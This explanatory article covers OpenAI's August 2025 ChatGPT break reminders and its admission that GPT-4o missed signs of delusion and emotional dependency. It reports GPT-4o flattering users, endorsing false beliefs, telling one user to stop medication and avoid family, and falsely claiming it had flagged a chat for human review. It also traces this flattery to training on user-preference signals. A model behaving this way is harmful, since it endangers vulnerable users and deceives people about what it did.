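# OpenAI's August 2025 ChatGPT break reminders and its admission of GPT-4o failures

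## What led to the announcement and what it promised

On 4 August 2025 OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a post about how it wanted people to use its chatbot. The company introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and promised changes for users who are in distress or face hard personal choices. It also admitted that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

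GPT-4o is a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, three days after the post.

GPT-4o's main problem was sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users rather than say what is accurate or useful. This only irritates most users, but it is dangerous when a user has a delusion, a fixed false belief held against clear evidence, because a chatbot that treats the belief as true or builds on it strengthens it. Constant validation can also feed emotional dependency, where someone relies on the chatbot for emotional needs in a way that displaces other people or harms their life.

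### The April 2025 update

The fullest account of how GPT-4o came to flatter people so heavily is a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously. OpenAI published its own account in two posts shortly after the GPT-4o update. The accounts mostly agree but differ on what staff had noticed before release.

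OpenAI described its training procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model writes replies to prompts, and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, including whether they are correct, safe, and liked by users. Training then makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The weight on each signal matters a great deal because a model rewarded mostly for pleasing people will learn to do that.

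For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. They then gave these to some users and compared the results, a standard industry practice called A/B testing. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had pushed since 2023 for OpenAI to track how often people used the product, and by April 2025 the share of users who came back daily, weekly or monthly had become an important measure.

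HH still had to pass a review by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which tries out each candidate by hand in what the company calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and its praise was excessive. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some had worried more about tone and style and felt the model was "slightly" off. The two accounts are consistent only if OpenAI was referring to the formal record of the tests. If the employees are right, people inside the company had identified the problem before the model reached hundreds of millions of users.

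OpenAI concedes that it had no deployment test for sycophancy and that it relied on good A/B test results over a subjective warning from its expert testers. Anthropic, a competitor, had already built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users started complaining right away. When one of them mockingly pitched a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US federal technology officials, collects several much worse replies. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Fortune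 pointed out at the time that this behaviour broke OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and explicitly rules out flattery.

On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

That previous version, GG, dated from late March. Altman had just admitted on X that ChatGPT had become "too sycophant-y and annoying", and he blamed more than one recent update, including GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved ChatGPT's math, science and coding. So OpenAI withdrew the worst update but made GG the default again, and it told the public that users now had a version with "more balanced responses".

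OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it said the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Because users like flattery, giving too much weight to the exchanges they liked had made the model more sycophantic.

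Wall Street Journal reporting suggests that the habit was older than April. Passages from a December 2025 Journal article, which ziyunli copied onto a personal blog, describe a method that OpenAI called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they picked. Early versions trained heavily this way did not get much better at science or reasoning, but people loved them. Engineers kept using the method in later updates even though some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. If that is right, removing HH could not have fully fixed the problem, because the underlying model already favored pleasing answers.

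OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy from then on and to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. At the end of July, however, Georgetown Law found that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

### The reports of May to July 2025

Altman had received an early warning in March, when he and other OpenAI leaders got a series of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. He asked a few lieutenants to look into it. But OpenAI's investigations team was then searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Most of what the public learned over the next few months came from journalists, who began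 to use "AI psychosis", a press term rather than a diagnosis, for delusions that arise or worsen during heavy chatbot use.

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, is one of the better documented cases. The New York Times reported his case in June, and The Star reprinted the story as *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). Torres had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May he asked it about the idea that the world is a computer simulation, and came to believe he was living in a false reality and had to escape it. ChatGPT told him to give up his sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety medication, and to have "minimal interactions" with friends and family.

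In July, The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025) described Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old man on the autism spectrum with no previous diagnosis of mental illness. Irwin had asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his amateur theory of faster-than-light travel. It told him that the theory was correct and that he could bend time. When he said he suspected he was unwell, it assured him that he was mentally sound. Within months, according to Futurism's summary of the case, he had been hospitalized three times, lost his job and been diagnosed with a severe manic episode.

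Irwin's mother later questioned the chatbot, and Gizmodo's *After a Deluge of Mental Health Concerns, ChatGPT Will Now Nudge Users* quotes its confession that it had failed to interrupt what "could resemble a manic or dissociative episode". The evidence for that failure is in the conversations themselves. The confession is poor evidence because a model that tends to agree with users will also agree with their accusations.

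At least one case ended in death. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* retells the account Kent Taylor of Florida gave the Times about his son Alexander, who had a history of bipolar disorder. Alexander had formed a romantic attachment to a ChatGPT persona and died in a confrontation with police.

The April update, HH, cannot alone explain what went wrong in Irwin's and Torres's cases. It was live for about four days at the end of April. Irwin's conversations about physics began in March, before HH existed, and Torres's began in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it.

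By November 2025 the reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries had counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The count includes only cases the reporters found, so it doesn't show how common such crises are, and some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have fallen ill in those months without any chatbot. The psychiatrist Allen Frances and his co-author Ramos surveyed reports about some 30 chatbots and mental health apps for *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025). They called their evidence "necessarily anecdotal" because nobody had monitored the harm systematically, though OpenAI had the conversations and could have done so.

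Before August, OpenAI mostly answered the press with one statement. In it, the company said it knew that ChatGPT could feel "more responsive and personal than prior technologies", especially to vulnerable people, and that it was working to reduce the ways the chatbot might unintentionally amplify "existing, negative behavior". Landymore complained in *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Missed Signs of Delusions in Users* that OpenAI had sent this same text for over a month, regardless of the case. The word "existing" implies that the problem began with the user, which fits Alexander Taylor's history but fits Irwin's case poorly. In July, OpenAI also told reporters that it had hired a full-time psychiatrist, which Frances and Ramos dismissed as a "flimsy public relations gimmick".

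### The announcement of 4 August

OpenAI reused parts of the old statement in the August post, including the line about prior technologies. It added three promises and an admission about GPT-4o, which it softened with the word "rare".

- OpenAI would keep improving its models and develop tools to detect signs of mental or emotional distress, so that ChatGPT could respond appropriately and point people to evidence-based resources.
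- Starting that day, ChatGPT would show gentle reminders during long sessions to encourage breaks.
- When a user asked about a high-stakes personal decision, such as whether to leave a boyfriend, ChatGPT would help the user think it through and would not give an answer.

Little of OpenAI's list could be checked at the time. The break reminder was live, but the change to personal advice was coming "soon" and the detection tools had no date. OpenAI gave no numbers for any of the three.

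OpenAI said it had consulted more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, including psychiatrists, pediatricians and general practitioners, to write scoring guides for judging long conversations. It also said it was asking clinicians and researchers in human-computer interaction to criticize its methods and stress-test its safeguards, and was forming an advisory group on mental health and youth development.

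OpenAI also described the April update as a mistake that it had rolled back, but did not mention that the rollback had led to GG. Someone who read only the post would reasonably conclude that the sycophantic version of ChatGPT was gone by May.

The post ends with a test that OpenAI set itself: "if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support, would we feel reassured?" OpenAI said that getting to an unequivocal yes was its work, which Landymore fairly read as an admission that it was not there yet. The test is a decent enough statement of intent, but it is close to useless as a standard because it depends on how OpenAI's staff feel and nobody outside the company can run it.

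### What became of the advisory group

OpenAI presented the advisory group on 14 October 2025 as the *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*, it had eight members at launch, including people from Stanford and Oxford. By June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six members, none of them from either university. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) repeated a criticism from the technology site Ars Technica that the council had no specialist in suicide prevention, although much of the concern came from a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

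The council's role is only advisory. In a separate post, OpenAI wrote that the members would help it "define and measure well-being" and set priorities, while the company "remains accountable" for its choices. This is normal for an advisory body, but it means the council's value depends on what OpenAI does when the council disagrees with it.

In October 2025 Altman announced an "adult mode" that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had not yet asked its new council how erotica might affect users' well-being, but said it would. When OpenAI briefed the council's members in January 2026, they unanimously opposed the mode, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependency, one of the two failures OpenAI had admitted in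 August, and that minors would find a way to access it. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* adds that OpenAI continued the work anyway, and that its age check had at one point misclassified about 12 percent of underage users as adults.

In March 2026 OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pushback from all three groups. The council got the outcome it wanted, but its unanimous advice had not been enough in January, and it is impossible to tell how much that advice mattered compared with the investors' doubts.

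### Return rate as a measure of success

OpenAI began its August post by saying that it does not judge ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It wrote that it also pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It added that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked".

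This isn't strictly a contradiction, because people use a good dictionary often but briefly. But the return rate doesn't distinguish good reasons for coming back from bad ones. Suppose two people open ChatGPT every day. One fixes a spreadsheet formula and leaves after two minutes, while the other has stopped seeing friends and talks to the chatbot until morning. Both count as daily users, even though the August post was supposed to protect people like the second.

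OpenAI had good reason to know this. HH had won its A/B test partly because people came back to it more often, at least partly because it flattered them. The company had also run a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this does not prove that heavy use caused those outcomes, but it does mean that heavy use is not a good sign in itself. A far better measure would be whether people had done what they came to do, a goal OpenAI named in August without giving a figure for it.

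Three weeks after the announcement, Frances called the news surprising and encouraging in Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025), but gave two reasons for skepticism: OpenAI and Altman had been deceptive in the past, and none of the other big AI companies had followed suit. (His title goes further than OpenAI did, and his main quotation splices the company's words about the April update onto its words about GPT-4o.) He based the first reason on OpenAI's history, from its founding as a nonprofit to the board's failed attempt to fire Altman in 2023. The second reason looks weaker, since other companies' silence does not make OpenAI insincere. It still matters, because a company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose users to rivals that do not.

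Still, Frances did not think OpenAI needed to be sincere. He had "absolutely no trust" in it as a public benefactor but trusted it to calculate its own interest, and he thought bad press and the threat of class actions could make safety good business. On this view, OpenAI may do the right thing for the wrong reasons, as long as it "stays scared".

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. When the Times asked OpenAI about its aims, the company used the phrase "healthy engagement" and repeated, almost word for word, its August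 line about users coming back because ChatGPT is useful.

A growth target does not prove that anyone loosened a safeguard, since there are harmless ways to gain 5% more daily users. But Turley was treating the safer model's weaker hold on people as an emergency, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI telling the public ten weeks earlier that its goal was not to hold their attention. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, citing The Information, reports that engagement metrics had begun to influence how OpenAI tuned its models, with the aim of getting people to log in daily rather than weekly or monthly, and that some employees objected.

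Then in December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the same kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. By their account, he believed that OpenAI had dealt with the method's worst effects and could now have its benefits. One person who had worked on the model remembered those benefits as a "wow" bump in daily users.

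OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers in August 2025 after users protested. It finally withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, over the objections of people who said they loved it. By then the company had little to lose, as only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but the Times had reported hundreds of millions, so the real number was probably several times higher.

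## Recognizing delusion and emotional dependency

The admission takes up one sentence of the August post. OpenAI wrote that there had been instances where GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", and began the next sentence with "While rare".

OpenAI had spent the early summer sending reporters the same vague statement, so naming the model and two specific failures was a real concession. But it gave no number and did not explain whether "rare" meant few users, few conversations, or few failures among users in trouble. It also did not mention that anyone had come to harm.

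Critics describe a worse failure than the missed signs that "recognizing" implies. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, describes ChatGPT telling users with increasingly grandiose ideas that they were "brilliant", and escalating until they were psychotic, even though it could explain why such behavior is wrong. If that is right, better detection alone can't fix the problem, since a model may recognize the signs and keep flattering the person.

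Chat transcripts mostly support the critics. Jared Moore of Stanford University led an analysis of 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mainly ChatGPT. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. That figure doesn't carry over to ordinary users, because all 19 people reported harm. But a model that had only overlooked signs of delusion or dependency would not have been sycophantic so often.

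### The Allan Brooks transcripts

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto with no history of mental illness, came to believe in May 2025 that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could break the internet. ChatGPT told him the fate of the world was in his hands and urged him to warn national security agencies. *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户* (Nolan, 2025), the Chinese version of a Fortune story, puts the conversation at a million words and 300 hours and the delusion at about three weeks, which would mean some 14 hours a day. Brooks escaped the delusion with the help of Google's Gemini, a rival chatbot.

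Delusion is hard to recognize from a single message. For example, a user might ask on Monday whether an idea about numbers is original, on Thursday whether it could apply to encryption, and a week later how to report a security flaw to the government. A security researcher might send any one of these messages, so the warning signs are their sequence and the hours the user spends chatting.

Emotional dependency is even harder to recognize than delusion. A model can compare a delusional claim with what it knows about the world, but dependency happens largely outside the chat. ChatGPT can't know, for example, that a user has stopped seeing friends unless the user mentions it.

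ChatGPT can misread even a single alarming message. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, gives the example of someone who says they can drive around the clock because two sleepless nights have shown them they are invincible. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might take this as play and subtly reinforce it by being curious.

In the same post, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. This is an especially bad way for a safeguard to fail, because people in Brooks's position have the longest conversations. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time", but it had left it out of its announcement three weeks earlier.

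Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read all of Brooks's transcripts with his permission. He ran some of them through safety classifiers, automated tools that check each message for a particular behavior. OpenAI had built these classifiers with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and, as Futurism noted, had made them open source earlier that year. The news report *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* says that, in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness.

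These classifiers avoid much of the difficulty because they assess the chatbot's messages rather than the user. They can show that ChatGPT spent days telling Brooks he was exceptional, without anyone having to determine whether he was deluded, a novelist, or a real mathematician. A single flag means little, since a chatbot helping with a spreadsheet also agrees with its user most of the time, but hundreds of flags in one conversation are cause for concern. It is unclear whether OpenAI was running the classifiers on live conversations at the time.

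OpenAI also missed a much plainer signal, one that a person reading its support email could have caught without a detector. When Brooks realized what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report itself, and it replied that it had marked the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident". *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) includes OpenAI's confirmation that ChatGPT has no such ability. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team about the "severe psychological impact" of the experience. Support replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. When he asked support to escalate the matter to the safety or legal team, he got a generic message about chatbots making mistakes.

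### How rare the cases were

OpenAI first published estimates of how common these problems were on 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in the second, with some overlap.

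So the cases are a small share of users but a very large number of people. The psychiatric experts interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries thought OpenAI might still be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. That category is much broader than people who show signs of psychosis in a given week, so the two figures don't conflict. But they suggest that a flattering chatbot could affect far more people than it does in any one week.

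The October figures don't show whether the August post was accurate. In August OpenAI said GPT-4o's failures were rare, but in October it counted users with symptoms, regardless of how well ChatGPT had responded to them. It also took its sample after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default. Checking the August claim would require knowing how often GPT-4o responded badly to these users in the spring and early summer of 2025, and OpenAI's October post doesn't give that figure.

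Rarity also makes detection harder, for reasons of simple arithmetic. Suppose OpenAI had a detector with 95% sensitivity, meaning it flags 95 of every 100 people who really show signs of psychosis or mania, and 99% specificity, meaning it correctly leaves alone 99 of every 100 people who don't. Both figures are assumed, and both are flattering for such a vague task. In a million weekly users, 0.07% is 700 people:

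- The detector correctly flags 95% of the 700, which is 665 people, and misses 35.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,300, which is 9,993 people.

The detector would wrongly flag about 15 people for each one it flagged correctly, or roughly 8 million false alarms a week across 800 million users. It would need a specificity of about 99.93% just to get as many right flags as wrong ones.

OpenAI made the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The 560,000 therefore probably include many people who were fine and leave out others who were unwell. These errors also mean that the right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. A wrongly flagged novelist loses almost nothing if ChatGPT just becomes a little more careful, but 15 false flags for each correct one would be intolerable if a stranger then reads the conversation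 or calls the police.

### What OpenAI changed

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On 3 October, it updated GPT-5 to respond better to these conversations without the reasoning models.

For the update, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing signs of distress in a conversation and good and bad replies to it, and used them to train and test the model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach.

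OpenAI published two sample replies. In one, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT answers that no outside force can do that, offers exercises to calm the panic and suggests talking to a doctor or a friend. In the other, a user would rather talk to AI than to people. ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to the good things people offer, not to replace them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The first reply is good. The second is sensible except for its closing question, which invites someone who may be too attached to a chatbot to keep chatting with it.

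OpenAI reported these results:

| Area | Fall in failing responses in live use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Score on automated tests, August to October | Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |

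The automated scores are the most impressive but deserve the least weight. OpenAI explained in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it had built the tests around cases its existing models were handling badly, and that other language models did the grading. The August model was therefore bound to score poorly. Still, 27% is remarkably low for a model that OpenAI had praised at the end of August for its improvements in mental health emergencies.

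The live-use figures are more relevant, but OpenAI reported only the percentage drop, not the starting rate. A 65% drop could mean that bad responses fell from 30 in a hundred to about 10, or from three in a hundred to about one.

The clinicians reported the smallest improvement, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which by OpenAI's own account was worse than August's GPT-5. One would expect that comparison to show the largest improvement. The test cases differed, so the results aren't exactly comparable, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Even so, a cut of around 40% in bad responses is probably the fairest summary of what OpenAI achieved for delusion and dependency that autumn. It is a solid improvement, but well below the 65% to 80% in the company's headline.

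### What outside testers found

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. They wanted to test both models in the ordinary ChatGPT interface and through the API, which software developers use, so they ran each of 14 opening messages in all four combinations. The messages involved conspiracy theories, psychosis or mania, and amateur science. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

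Two research assistants then graded each of the 1,120 replies for four harmful behaviors (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They scored the strength of each behavior from 1 to 3.

In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behavior as GPT-5. In one conversation about vaccine conspiracies, it offered to draft a fictional whistleblower memo about tampered vials, and later a fake internal denial to go with it. Both models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so increasingly as the conversation went on. GPT-5's timing was better because a user who is getting worse needs that help later in the conversation.

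GPT-5 was still sycophantic nearly once per turn, though, and flattered the user more often than it pushed back. It showed only slightly more helpful behavior than GPT-4o. In one conversation, the simulated user claimed to be riding in an ambulance and then to have reached the hospital, all while typing. GPT-5 responded positively and didn't point out anything odd.

The audit is small, and its two graders agreed only moderately. Its twenty-turn conversations were also far shorter than 300 hours, and the researchers used temporary chats, which switch off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. But they tested the ChatGPT product that people use, which mattered because GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API, although OpenAI presents the two as the same model. GPT-5's API results also reversed between mid-August and early October, from about ten times more harmful than helpful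 behavior to roughly the opposite. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a warning that a model can change completely under the same name. OpenAI's 3 October update may well explain the reversal, which would then be independent evidence that the update worked.

Researchers at Stanford and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, compared the same two models in October 2025. Nina Vasan, the psychiatrist whose Stanford lab worked on the study, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, some of it "beautifully done". But it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company had made "meaningful improvements" in this area. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on an earlier study of heavy use also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises,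 though it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

### From GPT-4o's withdrawal to late 2026

While paying subscribers could still choose GPT-4o, OpenAI redirected sensitive conversations from older models to safer ones, but this only protects users whose conversations the system recognizes as sensitive. The model remained available through the API even after its withdrawal in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, found that users attached to the model had begun making replacements days before the withdrawal.

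Later models are clearly better than GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, took conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions with chatbots, stopped each conversation at every user message, and had newer models write the next reply. GPT-4o's replies showed delusion-linked behavior, such as endorsing the false belief, 50.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Romantic and other relationship-building behavior fell from 36.0% with GPT-4o to 11.1% with GPT-5.4. The older GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.3% on delusion, which suggests that OpenAI made the problem worse with GPT-4o before making it better.

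A rate of about one bad reply in six is still high for someone who sends hundreds of messages a day, although Moore and colleagues deliberately chose harmful stretches of conversation. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies also still rose with conversation length, by about 4 percentage points for every 100 earlier messages they added, even after they adjusted for how badly the chatbot had already been behaving. The true rates in ChatGPT may be higher, since the test leaves out its memory of past chats.

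OpenAI made its tests for mental health and emotional reliance a standard part of its pre-release review, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, that the new model did as well as or better than its predecessor on every safety evaluation and improved on emotional reliance among teenagers. But a month later, Common Sense Media found that safeguards OpenAI had promised in ChatGPT for Teens were not working as described, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*.

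The company has also begun to address patterns that develop over days. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. In OpenAI's own tests of long conversations, the May update as a whole improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases. Cases like Brooks's call for this kind of summary, but OpenAI built the tool only for self-harm and violence. It mentioned biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions, but not delusion or dependency.

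Human reviewers don't fill that gap. Under the policy OpenAI described in August 2025, a small team reads the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others, and may ban them or contact the police. That wouldn't cover Brooks, who threatened nobody. The team appears overwhelmed even by this narrow task. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. It could not also review every possible case of psychosis. At five minutes per flag, the hypothetical detector above would require nearly 18,000 full-time reviewers.

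Human review doesn't guarantee the right decision either. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, employees discussed one user's violent chats months before a February 2026 school shooting that killed eight people. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's threshold for going to the police was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and that the company contacted them only after the attack.

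## Reminding users to take a break

The break reminder is a small pop-up that appears during a long conversation. The one pictured in OpenAI's August 2025 announcement opens with "Just checking in", followed by a note that the user has been chatting a while and the question "is this a good time for a break?" Below are two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

ChatGPT's reminder is a nudge, a prompt or design feature meant to change behavior while leaving every choice open. A user who clicks "Keep chatting" can carry on at once. A nudge depends heavily on its wording, and this wording is odd because neither button refers to stopping. A user could easily mistake "This was helpful" for a customer satisfaction question.

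OpenAI did not say how long a session had to last before the reminder appeared. Shibu (2025) noted the next day in *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?* that the company had not announced how often users would see it either. OpenAI wrote only that it would keep tuning the timing and form of the reminders so that they "feel natural and helpful". This is a strange goal for an interruption, since users may barely notice the reminders that bother them least.

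More than a year later, OpenAI still appears to have published no threshold for adults, and its 2026 posts about reminders for teenagers don't report any effect on how long people chat. OpenAI could easily measure this effect with an A/B test, which it used to choose between versions of GPT-4o, and could also check how people felt a month later.

Critics complained that OpenAI was treating ChatGPT like a video game. Games have long suggested breaks, but a game mostly takes up people's time, whereas ChatGPT can also convince someone that they have made a historic discovery, and a break won't correct that belief. In OpenAI's defense, the reminder is easy to add, and the company promised it alongside better detection of distress, which was supposed to deal with delusions. But the reminder can't make up for detection that fails.

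Breaks might still help with delusions if they lead users to start a new conversation. OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows, so a new one should be safer. But the reminder only suggests a pause, and someone who returns to the same conversation also returns to everything the chatbot has already said in it. Suggesting a new chat would address the problem more directly.

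### The case for targeting time

OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use is correlated with harm. Its joint research with MIT included a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and the month-long trial. In the trial, the heaviest users were lonelier, socialized less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text or voice and to have a particular kind of conversation, but participants decided for themselves how long to talk, beyond a small daily minimum. The trial therefore can't show, any more than a survey could, whether talking longer caused any differences between them.

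Suppose someone's partner has just moved out. They are lonelier than they were a month ago and talk to ChatGPT for two hours every evening, but the breakup may explain both. If so, cutting back on ChatGPT wouldn't remove the cause of their loneliness, and it might leave them with nobody to talk to. The chatbot may also make them lonelier by keeping them from calling a friend. A study would have to limit some people's ChatGPT time at random to tell these explanations apart.

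Time spent on ChatGPT could be a good warning sign of harm without causing it. In that case, a timer would help OpenAI find people who may be in trouble, but asking them to take a break would do little to help them.

### What a session timer misses

ChatGPT's break reminders depend on session length, so they can miss a troubled user whose sessions are short. A student who has fallen out with her best friend might open ChatGPT twenty times in a day, for five minutes each time, to ask whether the friend hates her. She would use it for 100 minutes in total without seeing a reminder. A programmer who spends four hours with it hunting for a bug would be interrupted, despite being fine.

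A survey of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 suggests that this gap is real. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked people who used chatbots at least weekly whether they felt dependent on them, and 74 said they did. The typical member of this group used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest, and reported that their use had increased a lot. Session length did not clearly separate the two groups.

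The finding is partly circular, since people may call themselves dependent because they use a chatbot so often. The survey also isn't mainly about emotional dependency. Most of the 74 respondents wanted to make life easier or improve their abilities, only five used chatbots for companionship, and on average they disagreed with standard questionnaire items about dependence. Still, if OpenAI wanted to find people who feel they rely on ChatGPT too much, the study suggests that counting visits would work better than timing them. Milton and colleagues say their results aren't enough to justify changing policy right away.

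OpenAI could also base the reminder on what the user writes. If the system detected that the student had been asking the same anxious question all day, it could suggest that she call someone. False alarms would matter little, because she could dismiss a mistaken pop-up with one click. Tone is a harder problem, because an upset person may feel rejected if ChatGPT suggests a break just after she has confided in it.

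### What reminders do in other apps

Researchers have tested reminders and interruptions more thoroughly on social media than on chatbots. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues) describes a three-week randomized trial with 70 iPhone users. Half got Wellspent, an app that shows a full-screen message when someone has spent too long on social media. As with ChatGPT's reminder, the user can dismiss the message and carry on.

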